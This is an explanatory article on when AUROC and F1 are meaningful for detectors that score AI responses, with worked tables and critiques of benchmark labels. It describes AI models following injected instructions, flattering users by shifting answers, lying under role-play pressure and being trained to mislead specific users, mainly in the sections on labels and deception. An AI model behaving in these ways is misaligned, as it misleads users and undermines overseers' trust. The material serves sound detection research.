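# When AUROC and F1 can be computed for detectors that score AI model responses

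## What do AUROC and F1 measure, and what must each row contain?

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and F1 are metrics that researchers commonly report for detectors of bad AI responses. A detector is a program that takes an AI model's response and returns a risk score, which should be higher when the response is more likely to show some failure, such as harmful advice, deception or an invented fact. Some detectors are classifiers trained for the purpose. Others are judge models, which are general language models instructed to grade responses, or probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The target model is the one whose responses are being scored.

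AUROC and F1 are computed from a table in which each row holds one response, its ground-truth value (the label) and the detector's risk score. Both metrics measure how well the scores agree with the labels. Any statistics library can compute them, but whether the result is evidence about the detector depends on how the responses, labels and scores were obtained.

### A guard on a chatbot

A guard is a second, usually smaller model that scores each of a chatbot's responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters. It reads the user's prompt and the response, and at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the response it outputs a probability that the response so far is unsafe. The guard's rule fires when this probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row, and the application can then cut the response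 off. For benchmark scoring, each response gets a single verdict, which is unsafe if the rule ever fired and safe otherwise.

A simpler guard gives each response one score and flags the response if that score is at or above a single threshold. Guards compute the score in different ways, and some never produce one. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on monitoring harmful dialogue, ran the guard ShieldGemma-9B under four policy guidelines and used the highest of the four unsafe probabilities as the score. For another guard, WildGuard, it parsed the output into a decision of harmful or not harmful.

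To test its guard, the company collects chatbot responses, asks people to decide whether each one is harmful, and runs the guard over the same responses. Each row of the resulting table contains an identifier, the prompt, the response, the label and the risk score. The label is 1 (positive) if the failure occurred, meaning the response is harmful, and 0 (negative) if it did not. The ten invented rows below omit the prompts and responses and are few enough to check by hand.

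| Row | Label | Risk score | Flag at 0.5? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 0.92 | yes | true positive |
| r2 | 0 | 0.15 | no | true negative |
| r3 | 0 | 0.41 | no | true negative |
| r4 | 1 | 0.81 | yes | true positive |
| r5 | 0 | 0.08 | no | true negative |
| r6 | 1 | 0.35 | no | false negative |
| r7 | 0 | 0.58 | yes | false positive |
| r8 | 0 | 0.22 | no | true negative |
| r9 | 1 | 0.67 | yes | true positive |
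| r10 | 0 | 0.30 | no | true negative |

Four of the ten rows are positive, which makes the base rate p equal to 0.4.

### Precision, recall and F1

At a threshold of 0.5 the guard catches three harmful responses (TP = 3), raises one false alarm on r7 (FP = 1), misses r6 (FN = 1) and correctly passes the other five (TN = 5). Precision is the share of flags that were right, TP/(TP + FP), here 3/4. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the guard caught, TP/(TP + FN), also 3/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

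F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 6/8 = 0.75

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A guard with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

F1 depends on both the detector and the threshold. With the threshold at 0.6, the false alarm on r7 disappears and F1 rises to 0.857. F1 drops to 0.4 at a threshold of 0.9, where the guard flags only r1. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial that uses constructed data, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) applied five rules for choosing a threshold to one set of scores and got F1 values from 0.515 to 0.738. When a missed positive was weighted twenty times as heavily as a false alarm, the rule with the highest F1 had the highest weighted error of the five.

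### AUROC as an area and as a count of pairs

AUROC uses every threshold, so it doesn't require choosing one. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls step by step from above the highest score. For the ten rows, the curve rises to a recall of 0.75 as the threshold passes r1, r4 and r9, moves right to a false positive rate of 2/6 as it passes r7 and r3, rises to a recall of 1 at r6, and then moves right to a false positive rate of 1. The area under the curve is (2/6 × 0.75) + (4/6 × 1) = 0.917.

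The same number comes from counting pairs. Four positive and six negative rows make 24 pairs of one positive with one negative. In how many does the positive row have the higher score? r1, r4 and r9 each outscore all six negatives. r6, at 0.35, outscores four of them and loses to r3 and r7. That makes 22 pairs out of 24, again 0.917. In general, with P positive and N negative rows,

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (P × N)

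AUROC is the probability that a random positive row scores above a random negative one, counting a tie as half. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses this definition for monitors of harmful requests and gives 0.5 as chance level.

The area and the count agree because of how the curve is built. It rises by 1/P each time the threshold passes a positive row. The strip of area to the right of that rise has a width of one minus the false positive rate at that point, which is the share of negatives that the positive row outscores. Adding up the strips therefore gives the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) states as a theorem that AUROC is one minus the average false positive rate, with the threshold set at the score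 of each positive in turn. In the table those rates are 0, 0, 0 and 2/6, so their average is 1/12 and AUROC is 11/12.

Ties are rare with finely graded scores but common when a detector returns only verdicts. If the ten scores are replaced by 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, fifteen pairs are in the right order, eight are tied and one is wrong, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.792. The guard's decisions have not changed, so its F1 is still 0.75. A comparison of two guards should therefore not use an AUROC from verdicts for one and an AUROC from graded scores for the other.

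### What each number leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all ten scores are halved, every pair keeps its order and AUROC remains 0.917, but F1 is 0 because no score reaches 0.5 and the guard flags nothing. For the same reason, AUROC doesn't measure calibration, that is, whether responses with a score of 0.8 turn out harmful about 80% of the time. Baygin and colleagues stretched and squeezed one set of predictions into three versions with an identical AUROC of 0.825. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, was 2.08 for the underconfident version, 1.04 for the one that was about right and 0.52 for the overconfident one.

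How serious this is depends on how AUROC is used. *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), a critique of high-impact risk assessment, argues that comparing models by AUROC leaves decision thresholds, class balance and statistical uncertainty unaddressed. McDermott and colleagues defend a narrower use. If a positive row is directly below a negative one, swapping their scores raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. In the table, swapping the scores of r6 and r3 adds one correct pair and raises AUROC to 23/24. Treating all such mistakes alike is reasonable when comparing methods before anyone knows how harmful each kind of error will be. This defence does not apply to a guard in operation, which has a threshold and whose owner has at least some idea whether a missed harmful response is worse than a needless interruption.

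F1 does not use true negatives. Baygin and colleagues held true positives at 90 and both false positives and false negatives at 10 while they raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.900, while the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts, rose from −0.100 to 0.899. For judge models, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) calls the omission a "fatal flaw" wherever both false positives and false negatives affect a comparison between models, because a judge can classify negatives poorly and still get a high F1.

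F1 also moves with the base rate, which looks odd for a metric that does not count true negatives. The explanation is that extra negative rows rarely arrive as true negatives only. If the guard wrongly flags one harmless response in six, then more harmless responses mean more false alarms, and precision falls. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes the dependence out. With TPR for recall, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the share of positives that the detector misses,

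F1 = 2·TPR / (2·TPR + ((1 − p)/p)·FPR + FNR)

The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of negative rows per positive row. If the example guard keeps its TPR of 0.75 and FPR of 1/6 but harmful responses become ten times rarer, so that p = 0.04, F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.26. In data constructed by Baygin and colleagues, a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.842 when half the rows are positive and 0.016 when one in a thousand is. AUROC does not change with p as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

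The base rate also sets a floor under F1 that readers easily overlook. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, which gives

F1 (flag everything) = 2p / (1 + p)

For the ten rows this is 0.8/1.4 = 0.571, so the guard's 0.75 should be compared with 0.571, not zero. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula as the best expected F1 that any classifier can reach by flagging a random share of the rows without looking at them. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every row the same score, calling every row positive maximises expected F1.

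The F1 floor varies widely between datasets. In van de Bijl and colleagues' datasets, it is 0.209 for a bank's marketing records, where 11.7% of the rows are positive, and 0.629 for a set of heart disease records, where 45.9% are. Two standard algorithms with default settings, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours, scored below the floor on the heart disease data. Collections of chatbot responses differ in the same way. Lenin and colleagues trained their English guard on two corpora, one 30.2% unsafe and the other 50.2%. Flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.46 on a test set with the first proportion of unsafe responses and 0.67 on one with the second.

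### A classifier that ranks well and flags almost nothing

AUROC and F1 leave out different things, so they can give opposite impressions of the same detector. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) trained an image classifier to score chest X-rays for 14 findings and tested it on 12,000 images. Averaged over the 14 labels, AUROC was 0.729 (95% interval 0.718 to 0.738), and it was better than chance for every label. At the default threshold of 0.5, average F1 was 0.031, and the classifier made no positive predictions for 11 of the 14 labels. Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, had an AUROC of 0.830 and occurred in 2.7% of the images, but the classifier flagged none of them.

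Most of the findings are rare, so a lightly trained classifier reduces its training loss by pushing nearly all its outputs below 0.5. The order among those low outputs can still be informative, and AUROC measures that order. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy attribute the failure to the threshold and the calibration of the scores. They recommend choosing a separate threshold for each label on validation data rather than using a larger network.

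Given the base rates in the study, a program that declared all 14 findings present in every image would have had an average F1 of about 0.096, roughly three times that of the trained classifier at a threshold of 0.5. Yet judging by AUROC, the classifier had learned something about every finding.

The study is a small internship project with 7,200 training images at a resolution of 64 pixels and a single training run of four epochs, so it would be a poor guide to what X-ray classifiers can do. But the gap between the two metrics follows from their definitions and does not require a good classifier. F1 can also be higher than AUROC. On a test set where 90% of the responses are harmful, a guard that gives every response a score of 0.7 has an F1 of 0.947 at a threshold of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.5.

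### When one class is absent

If the company tests its guard on a week of traffic with no harmful responses, AUROC is undefined because there are no positive-negative pairs to count (P × N is zero). The ROC curve can't be drawn either, because recall is a share of the positive rows and there are none. If all the responses are harmful, the false positive rate is undefined instead, and so is AUROC. No software can fix this, since AUROC compares two groups and one is empty. The company can still compute the false positive rate when all rows are negative, and recall when all are positive.

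F1 can sometimes be computed on a set with only one class. If every row is positive, no false alarm is possible, and a detector that flags everything scores a perfect 1. If every row is negative, F1 is 0 when the detector raises any false alarm and 0/0 when it raises none. Papers differ on the case where positive rows exist but the detector flags nothing. Precision is then 0/0, so van de Bijl and colleagues treat F1 as undefined, while the count formula that Baygin and colleagues use gives 0. The 11 silent X-ray labels are examples of this case, and the reported average of 0.031 results from counting each of them as 0. Baygin and colleagues also found that the widely used library scikit-learn returns 0, 1 or "not a number" for the undefined precision, depending on one setting.

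AUROC can be computed when a class has only a few examples, but the estimate is imprecise. Hernia, with 24 positive images out of 12,000, had an AUROC of 0.725 with a 95% interval from 0.615 to 0.820.

### Three requirements on every row

The calculations on the ten-row table took for granted that r6 stands for a harmful response the chatbot really gave, and that 0.35 is the guard's score for that response. Spelled out for all rows, the assumption has three parts:

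1. The label describes the response.
2. The response is a real one, which the target model gave under the conditions being tested.
3. Every row has its own score, which the detector computed from that row's response.

A row that satisfies all of these requirements is an aligned row. "Aligned" here means that the entries within the row match, not that an AI system is aligned with human goals.

A label can easily describe something other than the response. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a request for arson techniques. The request is harmful, but the response is safe if it refuses or explains how investigators examine a fire. The opposite happens when a model answers an innocent question with dangerous detail. They therefore label only the response and never carry over a label from the prompt. A label that does describe the response may still be wrong, and such errors also affect both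 metrics.

The responses must be real because the company wants to know how well the guard detects harmful responses from its chatbot. If a tester writes the four harmful responses by hand because the chatbot produced too few, the guard's AUROC measures how well it separates the tester's writing from the chatbot's ordinary output. The table doesn't show whether the guard would separate the chatbot's own harmful responses equally well.

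The score must come from the same text that the label describes. Chatbots often give different responses to the same prompt, so a score for one response and a label for another do not make a valid row, even if the prompt matches. *AERIC* avoids a similar problem when comparing detectors that can interrupt a response midway. It replays every detector over the same stored responses, so that differences between samples are not mistaken for differences between detectors. A row with a missing score is also invalid, even if the code fills the gap with a number.

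AUROC and F1 values don't show whether the rows meet these requirements. Both are calculated from the labels and scores, plus a threshold for F1, without using the identifiers, prompts or responses. If the ten responses were replaced with unrelated text but the labels and scores stayed the same, AUROC would still be 0.917 and F1 would still be 0.75. The code will return both values without an error as long as the two columns have the same length and both classes occur. Checking the requirements means examining the identifiers, the text, and the records of where each label and score came from.

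## Does the label describe the response, or only the prompt?

The label attached to a response may describe any of three things. A request label records whether the user asked for something harmful. A condition label records what the experimenter set up, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) telling the model to lie. A response label records what the model then did. Request and condition labels take little work, because whoever writes a prompt can label it once, before any model answers it. Response labels require a person or program to judge every response.

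When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, as in the arson example, the correct label depends on what the detector screens. The row is positive for a request detector, which screens prompts before they reach the chatbot, and negative for a response detector, which screens the chatbot's output and should let the refusal through.

### Refused requests in the ten-row table

Suppose r3 and r7 in the ten-row example are refusals of harmful requests. The scores are unchanged but are now sorted from high to low.

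| Row | Risk score | Request | Chatbot | Request label | Response label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.92 | harmful | complied | 1 | 1 |
| r4 | 0.81 | harmful | complied | 1 | 1 |
| r9 | 0.67 | harmful | complied | 1 | 1 |
| r7 | 0.58 | harmful | refused | 1 | 0 |
| r3 | 0.41 | harmful | refused | 1 | 0 |
| r6 | 0.35 | harmful | complied | 1 | 1 |
| r10 | 0.30 | harmless | answered | 0 | 0 |
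| r8 | 0.22 | harmless | answered | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 0.15 | harmless | answered | 0 | 0 |
| r5 | 0.08 | harmless | answered | 0 | 0 |

With request labels, all six positive rows score above the four negative ones, so AUROC is 1.0 instead of 0.917. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags four positive rows, misses r3 and r6, and raises no false alarms, so F1 is 8/10 = 0.80 instead of 0.75. The guard would have wrongly blocked the refusal in r7, but with these labels that counts as a success. The F1 for flagging everything also rises, from 0.571 to 0.75, so the guard's margin over that floor shrinks.

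Request labels can also understate a guard's performance. Suppose the company improves its guard to recognise refusals, and it now gives r3 and r7 scores of 0.05 and 0.03. AUROC rises to 1.0 and F1 to 0.857 with response labels, but both fall to 0.667 with request labels. If the company used request labels to choose between the two versions, it would keep the worse one.

### A set with 156 attacks and no harmless request

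In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested a small guard for Russian and English on 156 Russian dialogues that they had set aside before development. Every user turn is an injection attempt in the broad sense: 120 are jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), 22 are prompt injections in the narrow sense (text meant to override the system's instructions), 13 are requests for harmful content and one is an attempt to extract data. The replies are labelled separately, 85 as harmful and 71 as safe. Of the safe replies, 40 are refusals and 31 go along with the user without producing anything harmful.

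Request labels would be wrong for those 71 replies and would leave no negative class, so AUROC and the false positive rate would be undefined. F1 could still be computed, but it would be inflated. The guard flagged 66 of the harmful replies and 40 of the safe ones. With response labels, its F1 is 0.691, slightly below the 0.705 from flagging every reply. With request labels, all 156 rows would be positive, so the same 106 flags would all count as correct and F1 would be 0.809.

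The guard flagged 56% of the safe replies in the test (95% interval 45% to 67%), compared with 4% and 19% on the two development sets. These false alarms are the test's main finding, and they would disappear if each reply took its prompt's label, because every prompt is labelled unsafe. The guard saw each reply without the attack that prompted it, so it can't have been reacting to the request. Oblakov and colleagues suspect it was reacting to the style of the replies, many of which continue a role-play that the attacker started. They report an F1 of 0.953 on the requests themselves, but point out that a classifier that calls everything unsafe would score perfectly there.

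### Labels that record an instruction

Condition labels cause the same problem in tests for lying. Suppose the company runs its chatbot 200 times and, in 100 of those runs, uses the system prompt to instruct it to lie. The chatbot lies in 60 of those 100 runs and tells the truth in the other 40, as well as in all 100 runs without the instruction. A condition label would mark 40 honest responses as lies. The ranking of two hypothetical detectors, each returning only 1 or 0, then reverses depending on whether the label describes the prompt or the response.

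| Detector | Condition labels: AUROC, F1 | Response labels: AUROC, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the 60 lies | 0.80, 0.75 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Flags every run with the instruction to lie | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.75 |

Dropping the 40 runs in which the model disobeyed would make the labels correct. But a detector could still succeed by recognising the instruction, because the instruction would come before every remaining lie and before no true statement.

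### Failures that depend on something outside the response

Harmful content can often be labeled from the response alone, but other failures require more information. "Yes, you're right" may be a correct answer or flattery, depending on what the user said and what the model would otherwise have answered. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) call such failures relational, because each depends on a reference that the response alone does not reveal. For sycophancy, the reference is the user's belief; for deception, the model's own belief; and for prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the model was processing.

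In PrivacyLens, a benchmark for privacy violations by AI agents, each row has a list of secrets and is labelled positive only if the agent discloses something on that list. In one row the agent tells a neighbour how much a fundraiser collected, and the label is positive because the amount is on the list, though it is hardly sensitive. In another the agent gives other patients' surgery details to an outside charity, but the label is negative because those details are not on the list. When Guo and colleagues gave their detector the list, its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.95. Part of that gain comes from matching disclosures to the list rather than from being better at judging privacy violations, and a detector in operation would not normally have the list.

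A response label may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the response. Unlike a request label, it could have been different if the model had responded differently.

### Labels built by running a scorer on real outputs

Guo and colleagues built RLCDAlignBench, a collection of 44 existing benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, to test a commercial detector named Jev. Jev takes a text and a list of questions and returns a probability for each answer. For each kind of failure, they chose one of five small open models as the target, ran it on the benchmarks' prompts, and labeled its outputs with each benchmark's own scorer. The scorer was a fixed rule for 20 benchmarks and a judge model for 24. This produced 7,193 rows, and Jev did not receive the labels.

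Labels made this way describe the target model's own outputs and can change with them, but they may still record the wrong property. Guo and colleagues had direct support for only 11 of the 44 sets of labels. In those sets, either the label followed mechanically from the output and a known correct answer, or they had compared the scorer with human raters. One reader also audited 24 of the benchmarks by reading rows where Jev and the label disagreed. The audit classed eight benchmarks as having defects that change the label. For two of these, Guo and colleagues could compute a corrected label from data they already had.

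One of the two is Open-Prompt-Injection. In a typical row, the model's task is to decide whether a text is hateful, and an instruction hidden in the data tells it to decide whether a message is spam instead. The model answers "spam", so it has followed the injection. But the official label is positive only if the answer to the injected task is also correct, and the message is not spam, so the row is labeled negative. 83 of the 89 negative rows were like this. Jev's AUROC was 0.231 with the official label and 0.975 with a label for whether the response followed the injection. Only seven of the 300 rows are negative under the corrected label, so the 0.975 is stronger evidence that the official label was misleading than of how good Jev is.

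The other is a sycophancy test with trivia questions, in which the user suggests an answer. Its official label was positive whenever the model's answer was wrong. The target model got 44 of 50 questions wrong even when the user offered no opinion, so most of the positives came from the model not knowing the answer. The corrected label is positive only if the answer moved towards the user's suggestion, which reduced the positives from 123 to 15 out of 150. AUROC rose from 0.540 to 0.712. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.640 to 0.239, but the F1 for flagging every response fell further, from 0.901 to 0.182. When Guo and colleagues then added the true answer to Jev's input, Jev started to grade correctness. AUROC rose to 0.941 with the official label, which anyone tuning the detector on that label would have taken for a large improvement, but it fell to 0.288 with the corrected label.

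Four more of the eight benchmarks use scenes from text games. The target model picks one of two options, and the label is positive if it picks the flagged option, the one annotated with more bad consequences. In the three sets that tested Llama-3.2-3B, the model chose option B about three times in four. It picked the flagged option in 71% to 76% of cases when that option was B and in 16% to 26% when it was A, so the label mostly reflects whether the flagged option was A or B. Another benchmark, on gender bias, kept its labels but has a related weakness. Its prompts end by asking the model to make clear who takes the lead and who is more competent, so some difference between the man and the woman is nearly certain, and 84% of the rows are positive.

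Using the two corrected labels raised Jev's median AUROC only from 0.886 to 0.893, because changing two of 31 benchmarks has little effect on the median. A single reader did the audit and checked only rows where Jev disagreed with the label, so the audit missed any mistakes that Jev and a scorer shared.

### Why labels for deception are doubtful

Whether a response is deceptive depends on what the model believes, which no scorer can look up. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Labeling a response this way therefore requires a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to do. They describe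 three ways such a claim can fail.

One is conditioned behaviour. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice misleads Alice, but it may only be producing a trained response to the name. Smith and colleagues compare it with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without thinking about what its owner believes. To tell whether a model is producing a conditioned response or acting on what the other party believes, researchers need to vary the situation and check whether the behaviour follows those beliefs.

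Smith and colleagues also discuss role-play, using an example from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs or facts they have been given when under pressure. The system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident when the president arrives and asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and firm voice, and assured the president that everything was safe. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the system prompt. But a novelist who writes a lying character is not deceiving the reader, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was speaking to a president. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, all except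 Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that asking the question may itself have made the models suspicious.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Many deception labels come from comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure. If the two contradict each other, the second is labelled a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another developer's model. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this identity, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK persona. They conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" would be an honest answer that the comparison labels as a lie.

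They consider five workarounds and find each useful but incomplete.

| Workaround | What it offers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception | The label still depends on the model's belief, and the status of role-play remains unclear |
| Take the label from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | Deception that never appears in the reasoning gets a benign label, and future models may not write it down |
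| Train a model to hold a known belief or to lie | Researchers know which belief they tried to implant | Training may change behaviour without changing belief, and checking this meets the same difficulties |
| Study behaviour in realistic tasks | Actions are evidence of belief beyond what the model says | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks |
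| Train on simple cases and hope the detector generalises | This has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Without labelled cases of strategic deception, nobody can test whether it worked |

If labels come from a model's written reasoning, a detector that caught unspoken deception would get a lower AUROC, because those detections would count as false positives. A detector that only recognised talk of deceiving would get a perfect one.

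The argument weakens claims about strategic deception, but narrower labels remain usable. On three MASK sets, Guo and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.946 to 0.993 for Jev, using labels from a judge model. These results are evidence that Jev detects statements that contradict the beliefs the target model gave when asked separately. They don't establish whether the target model meant to mislead anyone, so a report of them should describe the failure as contradicting stated beliefs rather than as strategic deception.

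### Scoring with the prompt alone

One can check both labels and detectors by removing the response from the detector's input, or by training a simple classifier on the prompts alone, and computing AUROC again. In the ten-row table, a program that ignores the responses and scores every harmful request 1 and every harmless one 0 has an AUROC of 0.833 and an F1 of 0.80, even with response labels. Its F1 is higher than the guard's.

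A scorer that sees only the prompt must give all responses to the same prompt the same score, which can limit how well it performs. Let prompt i have aᵢ positive and bᵢ negative responses, with P positives and N negatives across all prompts.

1. A positive and a negative response to the same prompt always tie. There are aᵢbᵢ such pairs for prompt i, and each counts as half.
2. For two prompts i and j, scoring i higher puts aᵢbⱼ pairs in the right order and aⱼbᵢ in the wrong order. Scoring i higher is therefore better if aᵢbⱼ is larger than aⱼbᵢ, which is the case when prompt i has the larger share of positive responses.
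3. Ranking all prompts by their share of positive responses makes the better choice for every two prompts at once, so no other ranking can do better.

The best AUROC from prompts alone is therefore

AUROC (prompt only, best) = [Σ over i<j of max(aᵢbⱼ, aⱼbᵢ) + ½ Σ aᵢbᵢ] / (P × N)

Suppose the company draws four responses to each of three prompts, and the numbers of harmful responses are 3, 1 and 0. Pairing each of the 4 harmful responses with each of the 8 harmless ones gives 32 pairs. A detector that uses only the prompt gives the same score to both responses in the six pairs that share a prompt, so those ties count as 3. Between prompts, the best ranking gets 9 + 12 + 4 = 25 pairs right and one wrong. The highest AUROC such a detector can reach is therefore 28/32 = 0.875. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on these rows must be using the responses, but one with 0.85 might not be.

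If no prompt has both positive and negative responses, every aᵢbᵢ is zero and the bound is 1. This always happens when each prompt has only one response, as in the ten-row table. A prompt-only AUROC near 1 could then mean either that someone copied the labels from the requests or that the model reliably fails on some prompts and not on others, and the check cannot distinguish the two. With several responses per prompt, an AUROC of 1 is still possible if the labels were copied from the requests, because those labels never vary within a prompt. It is impossible if the labels describe the responses and the model has both failed and behaved well on the same prompt. If the labels in such a set never vary within a prompt, reading a few responses to the same prompt will show whether the model was consistent or the labels were copied.

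A label can correctly describe the response and still be predictable from the prompt. In some of the hallucination benchmarks in RLCDAlignBench, the target model judges whether a source supports a claim, and a row is positive if that judgement is wrong. The model accepted 91% to 97% of the claims, so nearly all its errors were accepting unsupported claims, which can be identified from the prompt alone. Jev did not see the model's verdicts, and its AUROC for finding the errors was within 0.03 of its AUROC for checking the claims itself. The labels were right, but the results are little evidence of how well Jev reads responses.

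Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, tested programs that check a statement about a patient against the patient's report and a cited reference text. They computed a version of the bound, the highest AUROC attainable without the report, by requiring that examples with the same statement and citation share a score. A simple word-based baseline that never received the report reached an AUROC of 0.966 on their main test set, higher than every general language model and every public checking program they tried. Most of the negative examples had a citation that did not support the statement, a mismatch that could be detected without the report.

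Their remedy was to compare examples that differ only in the hidden part. They paired patients with the same statement and citation but different reports, and counted how often the supported example scored higher. Any program without the report gets exactly 0.5. The general language models, which had scored below the baseline on AUROC, got 0.883 to 0.925. The equivalent for a chatbot guard is to count only pairs of responses to the same prompt. The three-prompt example has six such pairs. A high value shows that the guard uses the response, but not which feature of the response it uses. On the jailbreak benchmarks in RLCDAlignBench, response length alone reached a median AUROC of 0.908, presumably because refusals tend to be short.

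## Must the responses come from the model being studied?

A label can correctly describe a response that the target model never wrote. An on-policy response is one that the target model generated under the test conditions. An off-policy response comes from somewhere else, such as a person, another model or a template. Responses from last year's version of a chatbot are off-policy for this year's version. Off-policy collections are convenient because they are already labelled and researchers can run every detector on the same text.

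Off-policy responses, meaning text that the model being studied did not generate, can test whether a detector recognises bad text in general, but testing whether it recognises a particular model's failures requires responses from that model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination detection in this narrower sense, as recognising when a particular model makes false or unsupported statements. It has each target model answer prompts from 17 existing datasets, then labels the answers and runs the detectors.

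An off-policy AUROC also applies to the target model if the detector's scores have the same distribution for the target model's responses as for the off-policy ones, among both the positive rows and the negative rows. For a guard that reads only text, this depends on how similar the two sets of responses are. A probe's scores also depend on the model's internal state as it processes the text, which can differ between reading a response and writing one.

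### Reading a response and writing one

Researchers obtain a model's internal states for an existing response by teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the evaluation code appends a fixed answer to the query and runs the model over the whole text in one pass, instead of having the model generate the answer token by token.

Teacher forcing is harmless if the model being studied wrote the response. In a standard language model, the state at each token depends only on the text up to that token, so replaying a stored response after the same prompt reproduces the states the model had while writing it, apart from rounding differences.

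The difficulty arises with text the model would not have written. Suppose a chatbot would answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but the evaluation code feeds it the answer "Sydney". The chatbot's states may reflect the mismatch between the word it predicted and the word it was given, and a probe can learn to detect that mismatch. If another chatbot generates "Sydney" itself, it probably assigned that word a high probability, so there is little mismatch to detect. A probe that scored very well on the supplied answers could therefore miss the second chatbot's mistake.

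### When the writer predicts the label

Pooling responses from several models creates a different problem. *RAGTruth* (2024) contains responses that six models wrote from supplied documents or data, and human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the share of hallucinated responses for each model in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

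| Writer | Responses | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 961 | 4.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 930 | 8.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 982 | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 984 | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 939 | 40.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 971 | 51.2% |

A program that recognised the writer and used the writer's hallucination rate as the score would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on these rows. It would give all of a writer's responses the same score, so its AUROC on any one writer's responses would be exactly 0.5. A company with one chatbot needs the AUROC for a single writer, which can be much lower than the pooled AUROC.

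The label can be tied even more closely to which model wrote the response. In one block of role-play examples in their guard's training data, Oblakov and colleagues generated the harmful continuations with an uncensored 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and the benign ones with an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A guard could fit that block by telling the two models' styles apart, and doing so would also raise its score on a test set built the same way.

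Detectors can nevertheless learn more than which model wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a logistic regression on the internal states of an observer model, which processes the source documents, the question and the response but generates nothing. After training on 15,090 annotated responses, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on the RAGTruth test set across four observer models. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. These results are good evidence that the probe detects unsupported text, and the method also works for models whose weights are secret. Because the probe doesn't use the internal states of the model that wrote the response, it can't show whether a model's mistakes can be detected from its own states.

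### A probe that fell from 0.96 to 0.62

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers build the benchmarks. It evaluates 22 detectors on six datasets with twelve open models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but it tests all 22 only with Llama-3.3-70B. With the other eleven models, it tests a few detectors on two of the datasets.

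They call four of the datasets "teacher-forced", meaning that the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. This is a stronger condition than ordinary teacher forcing because it gives the model something close to an answer key. They call the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, "live-generated".

To measure how well wording alone reveals a hallucination, Hussain and Kantarcioglu computed the similarity in vocabulary between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. This text baseline uses no model, yet its AUROC was 0.98 on the question-answering set HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They flag any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline, on the grounds that the same surface differences can explain its performance.

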